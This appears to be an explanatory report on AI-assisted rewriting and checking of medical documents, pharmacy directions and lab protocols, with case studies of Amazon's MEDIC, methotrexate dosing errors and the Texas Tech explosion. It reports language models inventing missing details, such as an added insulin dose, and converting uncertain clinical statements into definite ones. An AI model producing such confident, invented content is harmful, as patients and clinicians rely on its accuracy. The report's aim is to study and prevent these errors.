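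Patients may prefer the less complete version of a document. They can judge whether it is clear, but have little way of knowing what is missing from it. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) compared simplifications by Google's Gemma 3 with simplifications by physicians, using 64 reports from a clinic for older people. Patient representatives gave Gemma's versions 17.3 points out of 20 and the physicians' versions 15.0. Both expert reviewers found the physicians' versions, which were about 65% longer, more complete.

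The best evidence for AI simplification comes from Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*. They had ChatGPT 4.0 simplify five German medical documents ten times each, checked all 50 versions against a list of the original's contents, and found no lost information. They then gave 576 people without medical training either an original or a simplified document. Readers of the simplified MRI report answered 80% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 54% for readers of the original, which is better evidence of a benefit than any readability formula.

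It contradicts the Bath results less directly than it seems to. Four of the five documents were reports of scans, surgery or laboratory findings, which tell the reader what doctors found or did. Only the discharge summary was likely to contain instructions for the patient. The checklist recorded whether each finding, diagnosis, procedure or result was present, so a softened warning might still have counted as present. The researchers also gave participants a version only after confirming that it was complete, a precaution that anyone using the method should copy.

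*Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of simplified health leaflets. Similarity to the originals was generally high, but accuracy ranged from 48% to 100%. The studies used different models, prompts and definitions of accuracy, so the range is not an error rate for any particular system.

### No repeat on a current model

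OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Bath test on a current model. Nelson and Wright call for one and expect newer systems to do better, especially if one model edits and another looks for omissions. The Bath team used GPT-4 for both. Nelson and Wright also note that the Injectable Medicines Guide was already well edited, which left little room for improvement. A hastily written local guideline might gain more from the same kind of editing.

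The closest test on newer models covers only changes in stated certainty, like the shift from "possible" to "probable" that the Bath pharmacists noticed. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 9,184 expressions of uncertainty from 1,200 clinical documents. They had gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 summarise the documents for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, the models preserved the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five expressions into definite statements. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this.

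All three models date from 2025, and none was its maker's strongest. Software picked out the expressions, and only 82% were correct in a sample checked by two of the researchers. Those mistakes add noise, but they don't obviously explain why the models' errors tended towards certainty. In a procedure, the same kind of error could turn "check whether the patient might be allergic" into a statement that the patient is allergic, or remove the reason for checking.

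Newer models have had mixed results on other tasks. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* found that GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 stayed highly accurate when they answered questions about eye conditions at a set reading level. They were writing new answers, so they had no original text to damage. In *DischargeBench* (2026), the more recent GPT-5.5 did better than every other model tested at explaining discharge instructions to simulated patients, but it covered only about 70% of the required topics, weighted by importance.

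Omissions are also the main problem in everyday hospital use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of their feedback was positive, but when they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information, although one summary described a patient's moderate narrowing of a heart valve as "severe". *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries and rated the AI versions as less complete than the physicians' and about equally correct.

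One way to avoid reversed words is to keep the model from rewriting anything. *SafeLLM* (2026) describes systems that answer questions about clinical guidelines by selecting the relevant lines and showing them in their original wording. The model can still miss a relevant line, and the language is no simpler for the reader.

Jones and colleagues recommend putting safeguards into ordinary software instead of the prompt, since a model may not follow an instruction. Their example, a check that every medicine is present and in the right order, would have found no errors in their own study because GPT-4 never changed a medicine's name or position. A program that compared every number and unit with the original would have caught the missing "/mL", and one with a list of easily confused medical terms could have caught "hypertension". Software can also block the output when a required item is missing,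 as Amazon Pharmacy's system for rewriting medication directions does.

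## Amazon Pharmacy's system for rewriting medication directions

In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe MEDIC ("medication direction copilot"), a system tested at Amazon Pharmacy. A language model labels the parts of a prescriber's instruction, and ordinary software either arranges them into a sentence or stops. The model writes none of the text itself, whereas GPT-4 wrote every word of the new guidelines in the Bath study and so could turn "hypotension" into "hypertension" anywhere in them.

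Prescribers send pharmacies directions in a mixture of English, abbreviations and jargon, often with typing errors. A technician retypes each direction as a sentence the patient can follow, and a pharmacist checks it. For example, the technician might change "500 mg before procedure" to "take one tablet by mouth before procedure" so the patient doesn't have to work out how many tablets to take. A near miss is an error that someone catches and corrects before it reaches the patient, such as a wrong direction that the pharmacist sends back. Amazon Pharmacy's system, MEDIC, suggests a direction to the technician, but the technician and pharmacist still decide what goes on the label.

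### How MEDIC builds a direction

The direction "take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain" has a verb (take), a dose (one tablet), a route (by mouth), a frequency (once daily) and some additional information (for pain). MEDIC divides the additional information into five types, including the reason for the medicine and the maximum dose, so it works with nine components in all. It processes a direction in three stages:

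1. Normalise the text. Hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge expand abbreviations and correct spelling. Shorthand such as "1 tab po qd" would become "one tablet by mouth once daily".
2. Extract the components. A small language model, DistilBERT, labels the verb, dose, route, frequency and any additional information. It is supposed to copy what the prescriber wrote, even if that is wrong.
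3. Assemble the direction. Software looks up the medicine in a catalogue, which lists the components its directions need and the expected values of some of them. It fills in a missing verb such as "take", puts the components in a fixed order and applies the safety rules.

To train the extraction model, specialists labelled about 1,000 past directions by hand. The team then recombined the labelled parts into 10,000 artificial directions. Some made no clinical sense, but this didn't matter because the model only had to learn which words were the dose and which were the frequency. On another 10,000 artificial directions, it mislabelled six of 160,484 components, four of them frequencies. The team generated the training and test directions in the same way, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the model handles the odd phrasing of real prescribers.

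### Five rules for stopping

A halting rule is a fixed rule that stops a system from producing text. MEDIC makes no suggestion in any of these situations:

1. An extracted component conflicts with the catalogue, such as the verb "apply" for a tablet.
2. A component has more than one value. "Take one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime" has two doses and two frequencies.
3. There is a dose but no verb, and the medicine needs one.
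4. There is no frequency.
5. The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

In tests, these rules stopped MEDIC on about 20% of prescriptions. When this happens, the technician has to type the direction without a suggestion. Amazon rounded the percentage to the nearest 20% for confidentiality, so the true share could be from 10% to 30%.

Stopping is useful because a model that writes freely tends to fill in missing details. Pais and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude some invented but realistic prescriber directions. In one case all three treated the medicine as an injection into a muscle, and in another they wrongly added "by mouth". These answers read like ordinary directions, so a technician would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

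### Comparing the typed direction with the original

A separate function in MEDIC checks what the technician types. It normalises the prescriber's direction and the technician's version, extracts the components of both, and compares them one by one. If the prescriber wrote "take one tablet by mouth daily" and the technician types "take two tablets", a warning appears before the technician finishes the sentence.

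The team tested this function on 795 past near misses, and it flagged 95.1% of them. It was less effective for verbs and dose forms, mainly because of gaps in the catalogue. Every direction in the test contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often the function would interrupt a technician who had typed correctly. Pharmacists had already caught all of these errors, so the sample excluded any they had missed, which may have been harder to spot. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that performance in live use differed from the 95.1%, which they attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

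### Why more training data did not win

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC's suggestions with those of two other language models on 1,200 prescriptions. One was T5, an older model that turns one piece of text into another, which they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of prescriber directions and approved versions. The other was Claude 2.1, a general model from 2023, which they gave up to ten examples in the prompt. Reviewers counted the suggestions that would have led to a near miss if a technician had used them.

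T5 had 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), and the best version of Claude had 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64). But on the prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion, T5 had 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC (0.33 to 0.92). Amazon published ratios and not counts, so the figures in the table below are calculated from those ratios, with MEDIC's total set at 100.

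| Prescriptions | MEDIC's near misses | T5's near misses |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIC made a suggestion (about 80%) | 100 | 58 |
| MEDIC stopped (about 20%) | 0 | 93 |
| All | 100 | 151 |

T5 was better at ordinary directions. It had been trained on far more examples, and it could correct grammar and handle complicated additional information. But more than half of its near misses came from the roughly one-fifth of prescriptions on which MEDIC stopped. T5's near-miss rate on those prescriptions was about six times its rate on the rest, although rounding in the figures means the ratio could be anywhere from four to 14. T5's confidence scores were also misleadingly high, so the team could not use them to decide when it should stop.

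The zero in the table makes MEDIC look somewhat better than it is. MEDIC can't make an error when it shows no suggestion, but a technician still has to write the direction, and these directions are the difficult ones. If technicians made more than 51 errors on them, on the same scale, MEDIC's advantage over T5 would disappear. But technicians would also correct some of T5's mistakes before the pharmacist saw them.

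The two systems might work better together, with T5 writing the directions and MEDIC's halting rules controlling when they are shown. By these figures, the combination would have produced 58 near misses on this scale, fewer than either system alone. Pais and colleagues discuss adding newer language models to MEDIC but report no test of this combination.

The comparison with Claude was less even because Claude's prompt included the prescriber's direction but not the details of the medicine, and limited its output to a suggested direction. Claude therefore had no way to reply that something was missing, whereas MEDIC had those details and could stop. When the researchers added the catalogue's details to the prompt in a small follow-up, the general models' answers improved, though difficult cases remained.

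Claude also made 5.87 times as many clinically severe errors as MEDIC, including one that added a bedtime dose of insulin and could have been lethal. MEDIC and T5 did not differ significantly in severe errors. All the models in the study are now outdated, so these ratios don't show how often a current model would make such mistakes. T5's results still show that a system that is more accurate on most inputs can cause more errors overall if it never withholds an output.

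### The trial in live use

Amazon then replaced its existing software with MEDIC for an experimental period. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%). Technicians accepted 28.5% more of the suggestions and edited accepted suggestions 44.3% less often.

The trial compared the pharmacy before and after the change, with no parallel group still using the old software, so other changes in the pharmacy could have contributed to the 33% result. MEDIC's suggestions and warnings ran together, and it is impossible to tell which had the larger effect. Staff also reviewed MEDIC's failures and used them to update it during the trial, so the 33% reflects their continuing work as well as the software.

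A near miss is an error that a pharmacist caught. If tidier directions made pharmacists read less carefully, near misses could fall while more errors reached patients. There is no sign that this happened, but the measure could not detect it, and the study collected no feedback from patients.

Amazon staff ran the study on the company's own data, most of which is not public. They limited it to directions with a single value for each component. These made up more than 98% of the pharmacy's directions, but the rest, such as those that give different doses for morning and night, are more prone to error.

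### Once weekly becomes once daily

People with rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and some other autoimmune diseases take a low dose of methotrexate once a week. Pais and colleagues illustrate a critical error with a methotrexate direction that changes from "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly" to "take 20 mg by mouth once daily". The original direction states the frequency but does not mention that taking the same dose every day can kill, so the weekly schedule is a hidden constraint.

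The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, says that taking methotrexate daily can cause mouth sores, liver and kidney failure, bone marrow damage, gut bleeding and death. This can happen even when each dose is a normal size. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* describes a patient who developed skin blisters and mouth inflammation after taking a standard 15 mg dose on five consecutive days.

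Suppose MEDIC has assembled the altered direction and now applies its halting rules:

| Halting rule | What the direction contains | Does MEDIC stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the catalogue | "Once daily" | Only if the catalogue specifies weekly for this medicine |
| More than one value for a component | One verb, one dose, one route, one frequency | No |
| Dose without a verb | "Take" | No |
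| No frequency | "Once daily" | No |
| Tablet or capsule without a dose | "20 mg" | No |

Four of the rules check only whether the direction is complete and has a single value for each component. "Take 20 mg by mouth once daily" passes these four rules for methotrexate, and it would be sensible for many other medicines. Only the check against the catalogue could stop it. The catalogue holds expected values for some components of each medicine's directions, but Pais and colleagues do not state whether the entry for methotrexate includes a frequency.

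MEDIC's design makes this error less likely. The extraction model picks out words from the text, so it can't easily produce "daily" from a direction that contains only "weekly". The error is more likely to come from a technician's typing or from a normalising rule that converts an abbreviation incorrectly.

If the technician makes the mistake, the comparison function should catch it, because it extracts "once weekly" from the prescriber's direction and "once daily" from the technician's. ISMP describes a similar case that did not involve AI. A doctor prescribed 15 mg once weekly to an elderly patient, but the pharmacy's label said to take six 2.5 mg tablets once daily. Nobody noticed for three weeks, until the patient asked for a refill and spoke to a pharmacist. The patient survived after a long hospital stay.

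A misread abbreviation is harder to catch, because the comparison uses the same normalising rules as the suggestion. If a faulty rule turns the prescriber's shorthand for "weekly" into "daily", MEDIC suggests "once daily". When the technician accepts it, the comparison function applies the same rule to the shorthand, so the two directions match and it doesn't detect the error.

### When the prescriber wrote "daily"

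Comparing rewritten directions with the original also fails if the original is wrong. In another case from ISMP, with no AI involved, a pharmacy received a prescription for 20 mg of methotrexate daily instead of weekly for a patient who had moved to a rehabilitation facility. The patient took 100 mg within a week, five times the intended amount, and died about a week after falling ill. The prescriber and the pharmacist both faced criminal charges.

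A direction typed from that prescription would have matched it perfectly. MEDIC's extraction model is designed to copy the prescriber's errors and leave any correction to the catalogue. Unless the catalogue listed an expected frequency, MEDIC would have passed along the fatal direction in tidier wording.

For methotrexate tablets, ISMP recommends that pharmacy software default to weekly dosing and, ideally, block every daily order until someone verifies that the patient has a suitable cancer diagnosis. The software can't forbid all daily doses because, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) notes in its review of methotrexate overdoses, some cancer treatments require them.

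Adding "weekly" to MEDIC's catalogue would create a conflict that stopped MEDIC from suggesting "once daily", whoever had made the mistake. However, it would not block the prescription. The technician could still type "once daily" by hand, and the comparison function would find that it matched. To prevent a death like the one ISMP describes, the rule has to block the order itself. In that case, the pharmacy's software produced a high-dose alert but allowed the pharmacist to bypass it.

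Software could also check the directions against the quantity supplied. Thirteen weekly doses of six tablets come to 78 tablets, about three months' supply. At six tablets a day, they would run out after 13 days. The check could detect this mismatch even if the prescriber had written "daily" by mistake, as long as the quantity was still the one for weekly use.

A more detailed direction can also make the error easier to see. In its 2020 guidance, *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, tells prescribers to write the day of the week in full. If someone changes "once weekly, on Monday" to "once daily, on Monday", the direction contradicts itself, and a patient might question it. MEDIC might also stop if its model labels the day as a second, conflicting frequency. Deleting "on Monday" because "once weekly" already seems clear would remove this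 protection.

### An old error that keeps coming back

Regulators have known about this error for decades. The MHRA counted 11 UK reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between 2006 and July 2020, some of them fatal. It traced such errors to every step of treatment, including prescribing, dispensing and admission to hospital. These reports give only a minimum count. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative used patients' charts to confirm cases at one large Californian health system and found a wrong-frequency error rate of 0.4%.

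In December 2025, the UK's pharmacy regulator wrote to pharmacists after a patient's methotrexate label gave the dose as once daily instead of once weekly, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC writes to pharmacy teams after methotrexate dispensed*. A US label revised in May 2026 includes the risk of medication errors in the title of its boxed warning, the most prominent kind (FDA, 2026). Pharmacist's Letter's *Prevent Mishaps Involving Unusual Dosing Schedules* explains that the new warning concerns fatal errors in which people took weekly doses every day. None of these sources attributes the errors to AI.

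Many pharmacies don't use the stronger safeguards that are available. *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* surveyed community and hospital pharmacies, found that the recommended measures were not widely in place, and recommended prioritizing strong barriers in software. ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still addressed accidental daily dosing of methotrexate in 2026.

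### Language models that review prescriptions

Someone has to write a rule for each medicine in advance. A language model that reviews whole prescriptions might find a prescriber's error without such a rule, if its input includes the diagnosis. Two recent crossover studies had the same pharmacists work with and without such a model to test whether it helped them.

The more encouraging result comes from a Shanghai hospital, where two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions, 62 of which experts had judged inappropriate (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*). The study used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model that ran on the hospital's own server.

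| | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions found | 34 of 62 (55%) | 61 of 62 (98%) | 62 of 62 (100%) |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged | 9 of 151 | 5 of 151 | 15 of 151 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.6% | 97.2% | 93.0% |

The pharmacists dismissed ten of the model's 15 false alarms and accepted the other five. They also dismissed one correct warning and so missed a problem that the model had found. Average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes per prescription, not counting the time the model took to prepare its comments.

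The software looked up each medicine by its code and added the relevant parts of the official package insert to the model's prompt. This reduced the share of prescriptions with false statements in the model's output from 19.7% to 4.7%. If a medicine had no entry, the software flagged it for the pharmacist to review manually, similar to one of MEDIC's halting rules.

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, got a weaker result in Singapore. Six pharmacists looked for 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented hospital cases, with or without comments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average accuracy was 46% without the model and 61% with it. Ong and colleagues conclude that the model improved performance, but accuracy did not differ significantly among pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together (p = 0.38).

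For errors in the dosing regimen, which include wrong frequencies like daily methotrexate, pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52% without the model to 43% with it. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model's general training had not given it up-to-date or local dosing rules, and that its wrong answers misled the pharmacists. But pharmacists using the model found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times as many as pharmacists alone. The model by itself found 52%.

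The difficulty of the cases probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The Shanghai prescriptions had a median of two medicines, and most errors were medicines that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, which a reviewer can check against the package insert. The Singapore patients had a median of 13 medication orders and often several diseases. The Shanghai pharmacists also had only one or two years of experience, so they may have had more to gain from help.

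Looking up reference text also worked less well in Singapore, where Claude's accuracy was 51% without the hospital's drug guidelines and 49% with them. The Singapore system retrieved 50 passages similar to the question at a time, so it could return irrelevant ones, whereas the Shanghai system retrieved the entry for one exact drug code.

Neither study provides much evidence about methotrexate specifically. The Shanghai pharmacists found all 11 dosage errors with the model's help and five without it, but 11 is a small number. Errors were also unusually common in the sample, at 29% of prescriptions. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the warnings are false. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 80% of the model's own warnings were correct in their sample, but only 35% would be correct if 5% of prescriptions contained an error.

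At the 0.4% error rate that the Sentinel Initiative found for methotrexate, the same calculation shows that about 4% of flagged prescriptions would contain errors. Among 1,000 prescriptions, the model would flag all four errors along with about 99 correct prescriptions. A pharmacist who dismisses about 25 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. ISMP's rule would interrupt pharmacists far less often because it applies only to daily orders for one medicine. A general reviewer is more useful for errors that no rule covers.

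*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test, in which a language-model system reviewed the medicines of 277 people in north-west England using their actual patient records. The researchers chose patients who covered a wide range of complexity and risk. The system's failures came mainly from poor reasoning about the patient's situation, and less from gaps in its knowledge of medicines. It was overconfident when information was uncertain, applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the individual, and made mistakes about how the health service delivers care in practice.

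A model with these weaknesses could identify methotrexate as a drug usually taken weekly and still handle a particular daily order incorrectly. That order may be correct for a patient with leukaemia but lethal for one with arthritis, so ISMP wants the prescriber's reason for it entered and verified before the software accepts the order.

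## The Texas Tech explosion and a limit that was never written down

In January 2010, two chemistry students at Texas Tech University exceeded a limit on batch size that their supervisors had only ever stated aloud. The students could not look it up, as a pharmacist can look up that methotrexate is usually a weekly medicine. They made about 10 grams of an explosive compound in a single batch, and it detonated while one of them was stirring it. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The accident did not involve AI, but people now give AI editors requests like "make enough for all the tests in one go."

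### From 300 milligrams to 10 grams

The fullest account is the case study *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Department of Homeland Security was funding the laboratory's work on ways to detect explosives. Students made small amounts of energetic compounds, which can suddenly release a lot of energy, and measured their properties. The injured student was a fifth-year graduate student who had joined the project about a year earlier. He had read the literature on similar compounds but had no formal training in handling them, and he was teaching a first-year student.

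For about a month, the two students made one compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. Then they made roughly 10 grams, although nobody weighed it. The product was lumpy. The senior student thought the particles should be uniform, so he put about half of the material in a mortar, wetted it and gently broke up the lumps with a pestle. He took off his goggles when he finished, then came back to stir the material "one more time".

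The students had sensible reasons for wanting a larger batch. Each test used up some of the compound, and results from different batches might not be comparable. One heat test needed about 2 mg and another about 20 mg. A third test, in which a weight falls on the sample, took 15 to 20 mg per drop and needed several drops from different heights. Ten drops at 20 mg each would bring the total to 222 mg, more than twice the 100 mg the supervisors regarded as the limit.

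By the same arithmetic, 10 grams would supply about 45 full sets of tests. A single 300 mg batch, which they already knew how to make, would have covered one set. The real programme may have needed more, since the other student wanted his half of the batch for further tests. Still, an editor that added up what each test required would have had good reason to propose a batch far smaller than 10 grams.

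### A limit that existed only in speech

The two professors in charge had told some students about the 100 mg limit and assumed that senior students would tell newer ones. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of it as a strict limit. They believed they should work with "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 mg. The limit had therefore doubled or tripled by word of mouth before the students planned the large batch. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's press release, *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011), makes the slightly weaker claim that "few" students believed in a strict limit. The laboratory had no written limit on quantity and no written protocols for making energetic compounds.

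*Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) draws on police and university records and gives a more complicated account. The adviser told investigators that she had instructed the students to make 50 to 100 mg, assumed they were doing so and never checked. Another researcher said the senior student had been scaling up since June 2009, first to between 1 and 3 grams and then to 5 grams. The researcher had told him this was inappropriate, and he had reportedly replied that things were "just fine", but apparently nobody told the professors.

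If that is right, 10 grams was the latest of several increases, and each one that passed without an accident would have made the next seem safer. But people gave these accounts after the explosion, and some of them had reason to defend their own conduct. The notebooks can't confirm or refute the accounts, because the entries had no dates and did not always give amounts.

The group had also received a clear warning. About three years earlier, a student mixed up units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known energetic material. When the student mentioned the amount at a group meeting, the professor immediately divided the material into smaller, less dangerous portions. The student who was later injured saw this. He therefore knew that 30 grams alarmed his supervisor, but he may not have learned what amount would have been acceptable, and he could easily have taken the incident as a lesson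 about checking units. The group did not report the near miss to anyone outside, and some later members had never heard of it.

### What the small wet samples had shown

In hazard analysis terms, wetting the compound was the students' control step, and its untested limit on quantity was a second hidden constraint. They had found that small amounts did not ignite or explode on impact when wet, and they assumed that wetting would control larger amounts too.

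A run of safe trials may not rule out a substantial risk of ignition, even for small samples. If the chance of ignition on each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.095, so 30 safe trials would be compatible with an ignition rate of nearly one in ten. The number 30 is an example, because the Board does not report how many samples the students had tried. None of those trials tested a mortar containing several grams of lumpy material.

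The lumps themselves may have contributed to the explosion. Keith Butler, a chemist at an ammunition manufacturer who reviewed the records for Kemsley, pointed out that a large batch can contain impurities that do not show up in 100 mg, or a more dangerous form of the same compound. He would have separated the lumps and tested them. Nobody could check this explanation, because the explosion and the later disposal destroyed the material. But the students had noticed the lumps only after scaling up, so the change in quantity seems to have also added a grinding step.

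Their confidence in wetting probably also made them less likely to wear goggles, because students in the laboratory chose when to wear goggles based on how dangerous a task seemed.

### Why size changes the hazard

Scaling made the accident worse, most simply because more explosive releases more energy. Under the Navy guidelines the Board cites, 500 mg can injure a person but not permanently, and the mortar held about ten times that amount.

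Scaling also creates a less obvious hazard in ordinary reactions that give off heat. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains in *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* that the heat a mixture produces grows with its volume, while the heat it loses depends on its surface area. A cube with sides of length L shows the difference:

surface ÷ volume = 6L² ÷ L³ = 6 ÷ L

In *Safety by Design*, Willmot compares a cube of 1 cm³ with one of 1 m³. The small cube has 6 cm² of surface per cubic centimetre of volume, and the large one has 0.06 cm², a hundredth as much.

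Ten grams is about 33 times as much as 300 mg. If the reaction mixture keeps the same shape, each side becomes about 3.2 times as long, so the mixture can produce about 33 times as much heat but has only about 10 times the surface to lose it through. According to HSE, thermal runaway begins when a reaction generates heat faster than the surroundings can remove it. The mixture then warms up, which usually speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. The same geometry caused the problem with the larger canning jar, where heat took too long to get in.

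This calculation illustrates scaling in general. It does not explain the Texas Tech accident, because the students had already finished the reaction when the compound detonated under the pestle.

### What an AI editor could have known

An AI editor given only the students' notes would have had very little to work from. The senior student's notebook had 14 pages for the four months before the explosion. Some of those pages were seminar notes, and the descriptions of experiments were vague. The other student kept an undated typed summary.

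Those notes would have been enough to identify the general hazard, because they named energetic materials and advice about scaling is easy to find. OSHA's *National Research Council Recommendations Concerning Chemical Hygiene in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory)*, an appendix from the US workplace safety regulator, warns that scale-ups "pose special risks" and deserve extra review beforehand. An AI editor should not write a scaled-up protocol for an explosive. It could reasonably help scale up less dangerous reactions, but it would have the same difficulty finding the local limit.

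General knowledge would not have supplied the figure of 100 mg, because laboratories set very different limits:

| Laboratory or programme | Limit on energetic material |
|---|---|
| A research group at the University of Utah, for sensitive explosives | 10 mg |
| Texas Tech laboratory, before the accident | 100 mg, spoken only |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, as a former chemist recalled | 500 mg |
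| The research programme that included Texas Tech, after the accident | 500 mg |
| Texas Tech laboratory, after the accident | 50 mg |

The first and third figures come from Kemsley, and the rest come from the Board. An editor that used the Los Alamos figure could have cited a respectable source and still allowed five times the local limit.

Asking the students about the limit would have helped somewhat. Their honest answer, 200 to 300 mg, would have been wrong, but it would have shown that 10 grams was far more than they considered normal. Only the professors could have supplied the right number, so the most useful reply would have been to advise the students to stop and ask the professors. The students might not have taken this advice, given how the senior student reportedly answered the colleague who objected.

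Even if the notes had included the line "maximum batch 100 mg", an editor that multiplied every quantity by 33 might have changed the limit to 3.3 grams. Giving the reason beside the number would help prevent this by making clear that the limit does not increase with the recipe. The University of Illinois similarly advises researchers, in its guidance on scaling up, to explain why a technique is critical.

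Gaulin's *New ACS Laboratory Safety Report Raises Expectations for Research and Academic Labs* describes electronic notebooks that use AI to warn researchers when a measurement exceeds a safe limit. Such software could catch an error like the one at Texas Tech, but only if someone first entered the limit, which was never written down.

### How a chemical plant reviews a change

In industry, a change like this would go through a formal review called management of change. The US requirements are in paragraph (l) of the process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), which covers workplaces with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. According to guidance attached to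 the rule, these changes include experiments, changes in production rate and raw materials, and temporary changes, which have caused a number of catastrophes.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. This exemption is reasonable for a new valve of the same type, but it relies on the specification being complete. Lactose would have counted as a replacement in kind for the calcium sulphate in phenytoin capsules if the specification had required only a harmless filler.

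The employer's procedures must address five points before a change. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical form entries for the 10-gram batch.

| What the rule requires | Possible entry for the larger batch |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | One batch for every test, to avoid differences between batches |
| Effect on safety and health | At least 33 times the usual amount; nobody has tested wetting at this scale |
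| Changes to operating procedures | Blast shield, goggles throughout, small portions only |
| Time period | One batch |
| Authorisation | Both professors, who believe the limit is 100 mg |

The second and last entries would probably have stopped the plan. The form would not have covered the lumps, because nobody had seen them yet, but grinding them would have counted as another change and needed its own review.

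Before the altered process starts, the employer must also inform and train its operators and any maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects. It must then update the written procedures and safety information. In a laboratory, it would make sense to tell everyone else present as well, since the student was working without a blast shield at a bench in the middle of the room.

A different paragraph of the rule might have helped the Texas Tech students even more. It requires the employer to write down the maximum intended quantity of each process's chemicals and the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. Without a written limit, a person may not realise that they are proposing a change. The students considered 300 mg normal, though it was already three times what their supervisors intended.

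The process safety rule did not apply to this laboratory. Federal workplace safety rules do not bind public employers in Texas, and the state had not extended such rules to them. The process safety rule is also meant for industrial quantities, and the thresholds for its listed chemicals start at 100 pounds (about 45 kg). Texas Tech had voluntarily modelled its safety plan on a separate federal standard for laboratories, but that standard mainly concerns toxic exposure. The university's plan required written procedures for work with cancer-causing substances, for example, but not for work with explosives.

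### Whether such a review is too heavy for research

A research chemist may change something every day, while a chemical plant may run one process for years. If each new solvent needed a five-part form and two signatures, little research would get done, and people would soon fill in the forms without thinking. Some Texas Tech professors already felt that safety inspections inhibited their research, and said they could not "babysit" their students. The Board accepts that industrial methods need adapting before laboratories use them.

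The industrial rule is less rigid than this objection suggests. Under its guidance, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) adapts the idea further, recommending setting thresholds where they matter, making sure everyone understands them, and naming who may authorise work beyond them. One of its examples is a threshold for scaling up energetic materials.

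At Texas Tech, a threshold of 100 mg would have let the students vary their experiments freely below that amount, but they would have had to talk to a professor before making the 10-gram batch. That is a small burden compared with the accident, after which the laboratory stopped its work with energetic materials for about four months and partner universities stopped theirs for up to ten.

Thresholds depend on someone foreseeing which variable matters. A limit on quantity would not trigger a review if a student kept the batch small but used a more sensitive compound. The American Chemical Society also lists less obvious changes, including older or newer materials, a trace contaminant, a more humid room and the loss of an experienced colleague. It adds that people who don't know why a precaution exists are unlikely to notice when a change undermines it. Its guide therefore also recommends peer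 review and methods such as HAZOP, the step-by-step questioning applied earlier to the chilli recipe.

Other research organisations already use formal reviews. The Department of Energy's explosives manual requires contractors to request exemptions from mandatory safety rules in writing, and an experienced engineer reviews each request. Mattox, Pham and colleagues (2023) describe a safety form for chemical synthesis at the Molecular Foundry, a research facility that the department funds. These examples show that such reviews are practical in research, but they don't show how many accidents the reviews prevent.

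### The Board's recommendations and what followed

The Board made four recommendations in October 2011. It asked OSHA to publish a bulletin on physical hazards in laboratories, such as explosions and fires, and to share the lessons of the case. It asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on assessing hazards in research. It asked Texas Tech to extend its safety plan to physical hazards and check that people followed it, and to set up a system for reporting incidents and near misses.

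OSHA's non-mandatory appendix on laboratory safety now includes the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's lessons, among them the need for specific written protocols. The American Chemical Society responded to the Board's recommendation with its 2015 guide. The Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* says that the guide exceeded what the Board had requested.

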